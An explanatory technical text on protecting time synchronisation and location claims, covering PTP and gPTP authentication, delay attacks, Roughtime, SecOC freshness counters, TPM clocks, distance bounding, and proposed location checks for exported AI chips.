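PTP has to be far more precise than NTP, which makes it harder to protect. The 2019 edition of its standard, IEEE 1588, describes several optional security measures. In *Evaluation of PTP Security Controls on gPTP*, Fotouhi, Buscemi and colleagues reviewed these measures for use in industrial and vehicle networks.

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
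| Immediate authentication | Each message has a check value computed with a key that the whole group shares | Any device with the key can forge messages |
| Delayed authentication | The sender publishes the key after the message, as OSNMA does | It does not cover the fields that switches must change |
| MACsec | Neighbouring devices encrypt and authenticate everything on the link between them | Encryption can add variable delays |
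| IPsec | Devices encrypt traffic between internet addresses | Switches cannot recognise the PTP messages they need to timestamp |
| Redundancy | Clocks compare several masters, paths or outside sources | Cost and complexity |
| Monitoring | Software looks for jumps in clock offset, frequency or link delay | It detects attacks but does not prevent them |

Fields that switches must change are particularly hard to protect. A PTP switch measures how long it held a time message and adds this to a correction field, which the next clock uses in its calculation. The original sender cannot compute this correction in advance, so its check value for delayed authentication does not cover the field. With immediate authentication, each switch computes a new check value using the group key. Fotouhi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an attacker who had obtained this key from one device could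 falsify the correction field without detection.

Some of these options do not suit gPTP, the version of PTP used in cars and defined by IEEE 802.1AS. IPsec can't protect it because gPTP works below the level of internet addresses. Delayed authentication also fits poorly, since gPTP switches rewrite many more fields than ordinary PTP switches do. Fotouhi and colleagues judged redundant clocks too costly and complex for cars at present. On a test network of three small computers, they used the group key to add one check value for the whole message, and added another for the fields that never change. An outsider without the group key could not alter the changeable fields undetected, but a compromised device inside the network still could.

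AUTOSAR, the industry partnership that sets common software standards for cars, specifies its own method for authenticating time messages. In *Enabling the Security of Global Time in Software-Defined-Vehicles (SGTS, MACsec)*, Kumaraswamy and Rus (2024) measured how this method and MACsec affect the precision of a car's shared clock. They emphasise that engineers have to trade some precision for security.

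Delay attacks can do more damage in gPTP than in NTP. Each gPTP device measures the delay of its link separately from the time messages, then adds that delay to the times it receives. If an attacker delays only the time messages by 10 microseconds, the link measurement stays normal and the clock ends up 10 microseconds behind. In NTP, the same attack would cause an error of 5 microseconds. *NTS4PTP* (Langer and Bermbach, 2026) states that cryptography cannot prevent such attacks and that complete protection of PTP is not technically feasible.

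Langer and Bermbach's draft deals with another gap, how devices get their keys. Engineers can install fixed keys by hand, but O'Donoghue (2025), in *1588 Update*, describes this as suitable only for getting started. The draft adapts the NTS key exchange to PTP. A group of clocks can get a shared key from a key server, or a single client can get an encrypted ticket, similar to an NTS cookie, for one time server.

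Langer and Bermbach note that the 2019 standard does not specify clearly enough how to stop replay and spoofing. O'Donoghue (2026), in *IEEE 1588 Update @ IETF 126*, lists the amendment meant to correct such faults as still being drafted. In July 2026, the working group expected it to take another six to ten months.

### Roughtime

NTS proves which server sent a time, but not that the time is right. Roughtime, a separate protocol, lets clients expose a server that signs a false time. It also works on a device with no information about the date, because the client already has a list of servers and their long-term public keys and does not need to check a certificate's expiry date.

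*Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes a protocol in which the client sends a random number and the server signs a reply that depends on it. The reply gives a time M and a radius R, both in seconds, and the server guarantees that the true time was between M − R and M + R when it processed the request. To save work, the server can combine many requests in a Merkle tree and sign only the root. Because the signature depends on the client's random number, the server must have signed after the client sent the request, so a delay can make the reply out of date by no more than the round-trip time.

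The client then sends a request to another server. This time, it makes the number by hashing the first server's whole reply together with a new random value. The second server could not have signed a reply to that number before the first reply existed, so the two signatures prove the order of the replies. For any earlier reply 1 and later reply 2, honest servers must satisfy

M₁ − R₁ ≤ M₂ + R₂

Suppose server A replies with 12:10:00 and a radius of three seconds, and server B then replies with 12:00:05 and the same radius. A's reply means the time was at least 12:09:57. B's later reply means it was no later than 12:00:08. At least one of the replies must be wrong, and the client can send both to anyone as proof.

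One pass through the servers does not always reveal a contradiction. If A had replied with 11:50:00 and B with 12:00:05, the two times could mean that ten minutes had passed between the replies. The client therefore queries the servers again in the same order. A's second reply, 11:50:01, would then contradict B's earlier reply of 12:00:05.

The proof does not identify the false server or show whether the error was deliberate or a fault. Ladd and Dansarie require at least three working servers run by different organisations, so that when two replies disagree, a third can indicate which is wrong. They leave others to decide who judges the reports and removes bad servers from the lists. Someone who steals a server's temporary signing key can sign any timestamp within the key's validity period, which is another reason to query several servers.

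Roughtime is too imprecise to synchronise sensors, but it can limit errors in more precise sources. If a computer's clock is accurate to within 10 seconds and drifts by at most 15 parts per million, it will still be accurate to within about 19 seconds a week later. The computer can reject any NTP time outside that range. An error of 19 seconds is also small enough for a satellite receiver to use OSNMA's slow tags.

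The IESG, the IETF's steering group, approved Roughtime for publication as an experimental protocol in March 2026. McDonald (2026) wrote in *Document Action* that cloud and content-delivery companies already used it widely. In July, the document was with the IETF's editors, and tests showed that programs written for different drafts did not always work together. The project's mailing list had no announcement of a final version by 1 October (IETF, 2026).

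### Timestamps and messages inside the machine

A machine that receives the correct time still has to attach it to the right measurement. Even with a hardware timestamp, the driver has to copy the value into a message, and malicious software with enough privileges can change it at that step. If the sensor signs each measurement together with its timestamp, the recipient can detect such changes, but few sensors do this.

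A monotonic counter, which can only increase, protects the order of events even when the date is wrong. If the entries in a log are numbered 41, 42 and 44, an investigator can see that entry 43 is missing even if someone set the clock back. The counter has to keep its value through a restart, or an attacker could reboot the machine and reuse old numbers.

Cars use counters to stop replay on their internal networks. AUTOSAR's Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC) adds a freshness value and an authentication code to a message. The code is computed from the data, the freshness value and a secret key. Messages have little space, so one standard profile sends only the last 8 bits of the freshness value and 24 bits of the code. The receiver works out the rest of the freshness value from the last message it accepted.

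Suppose the last accepted message was number 999. The sender computes the code for the next message using its full number, 1,000, but transmits only that number's remainder after division by 256, which is 232. The receiver finds the next number above 999 with that remainder, which is 1,000, and checks the code against it. If an attacker now replays message 900, whose remainder is 132, the receiver takes its number to be 1,156, the next one above 1,000 with that remainder. The old code does not match that number, so the receiver rejects the message.

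The counter proves that a message is new to the receiver, but not that it is recent. If an attacker holds back message 1,001 and everything after it for two seconds, message 1,001 is still next in the sequence and passes the check. A receiver that expects a message every ten milliseconds can raise an alarm when none arrives. SecOC can use the time instead of a counter as its freshness value, but the check then depends on the car's shared clock, which also needs protection.

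The robot software ROS 2 can authenticate and encrypt messages if the developer turns this on. Each program then has a certificate and a signed list of the data streams it may publish or read. This would stop a malicious program from sending old laser scans under the LiDAR's name, as happened in the DejaVu experiments. An attacker who took over the real LiDAR program could still send them.

Many computers also contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a clock that software can move forward but not back. The chip can sign the clock reading together with a count of restarts, which makes it hard to hide a reset. However, the clock runs only while the chip has power, so software needs an outside source to convert its reading into a date. An attacker who controls the operating system can also carry out a delay attack inside the machine by holding back the chip's reply.

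### A compromised signing device

All these methods fail if an attacker controls the device that signs or authenticates the data, because a false value with a valid signature passes the recipient's check. Storing the key in a security chip prevents the attacker from copying it, but not from sending the chip false data to sign.

The damage from a stolen key depends on which devices rely on it. If a LiDAR has its own private key, a compromise affects only that LiDAR's data. If a group of devices shares a PTP key, one compromised device can pose as the master clock for the whole group. In the suggested NTS design, someone who steals the master key for the cookies can impersonate the time server to all its clients. Operators can limit the harm by giving each device its own key and changing master keys often, but they can detect a false value only by comparing it with an independent source.

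### Proving a location to someone else

A satellite receiver lets a machine find its own position, but does not prove that position to anyone else. The machine's owner may have a reason to lie, as a lorry driver might with a tachograph, and can falsify the receiver's input or output. Distance bounding avoids this problem because the party checking the location makes the measurement.

The verifier sends an unpredictable number, and the device replies with an answer that only its secret key can produce. If the reply arrives after time t, the signal cannot have travelled further than light does in that time, there and back:

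distance ≤ ct/2

A device that replies within one millisecond can be at most 300,000 km/s × 0.001 s / 2 = 150 kilometres from the verifier. The limit would be about 100 kilometres if the signal travelled through optical fibre, but a cautious verifier assumes the speed of light in a vacuum because the device's owner might have a faster radio link.

Any time the device spends computing its answer makes it appear further away. If a signature takes two milliseconds, the upper limit on the device's distance grows by 300 kilometres. In protocols for short distances, such as those for car keys, the devices therefore prepare the secret values beforehand and exchange single bits that need almost no computing.

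An attacker can delay a reply to make a device look more distant, but cannot make the reply travel faster than light. A fast reply can therefore prove that the device is near a certain place, but a slow reply does not prove that it is far away. The verifier can repeat the test many times and keep only the fastest reply, which removes most of the effect of network congestion.

### Location checks for AI chips

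Distance bounding has become a policy question because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have sent some there through other countries. A chip with a secret key could regularly prove its approximate location to trusted servers called landmarks.

Suppose an exporter sells chips to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. If the chip's fastest reply to the landmark takes six milliseconds, the chip is within 900 kilometres of Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,900 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. If the fastest reply took 14 milliseconds, the limit would be 2,100 kilometres, which includes part of Hainan, so the test would be inconclusive.

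The main legislative proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would give the US Commerce Department 180 days to require a location check on covered chips before export. Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks, but no general US export rule required them by the end of 2025.

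Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has developed software that could help locate its chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that customers could choose whether to install it, that it would be available first on Blackwell chips, and that it would estimate location partly from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Because the software is optional, it can help honest data centres keep track of their chips, but smugglers would not install it.

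Nvidia's chief security officer argued in August 2025 against building remote controls into chips, because hackers could exploit them. This objection is strongest against a "kill switch" that can disable a chip. A location check only has to answer a random challenge, so it can be much simpler, although any added function can contain flaws. The bill also orders a study of further security mechanisms, so buyers may suspect that more controls will follow a location check. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, citing American calls for tracking features. Such suspicion could lead customers to buy from other suppliers.

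A smuggler might also extract a chip's key and put it in a cheap device near the landmark. The test would then measure the distance to that device, while the chip could be anywhere. Extracting a key from well-designed hardware is difficult, but a smuggler can work on the chip for months, and a shipment may be worth millions of dollars.

Enforcement would be difficult even if the keys remained secret. A chip that stops responding may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or in a data centre that keeps its computers off the internet for security. Officials would have to follow up each case, possibly with an inspection. A location check also would not reveal who is using a chip, since a company in China can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without moving any hardware.
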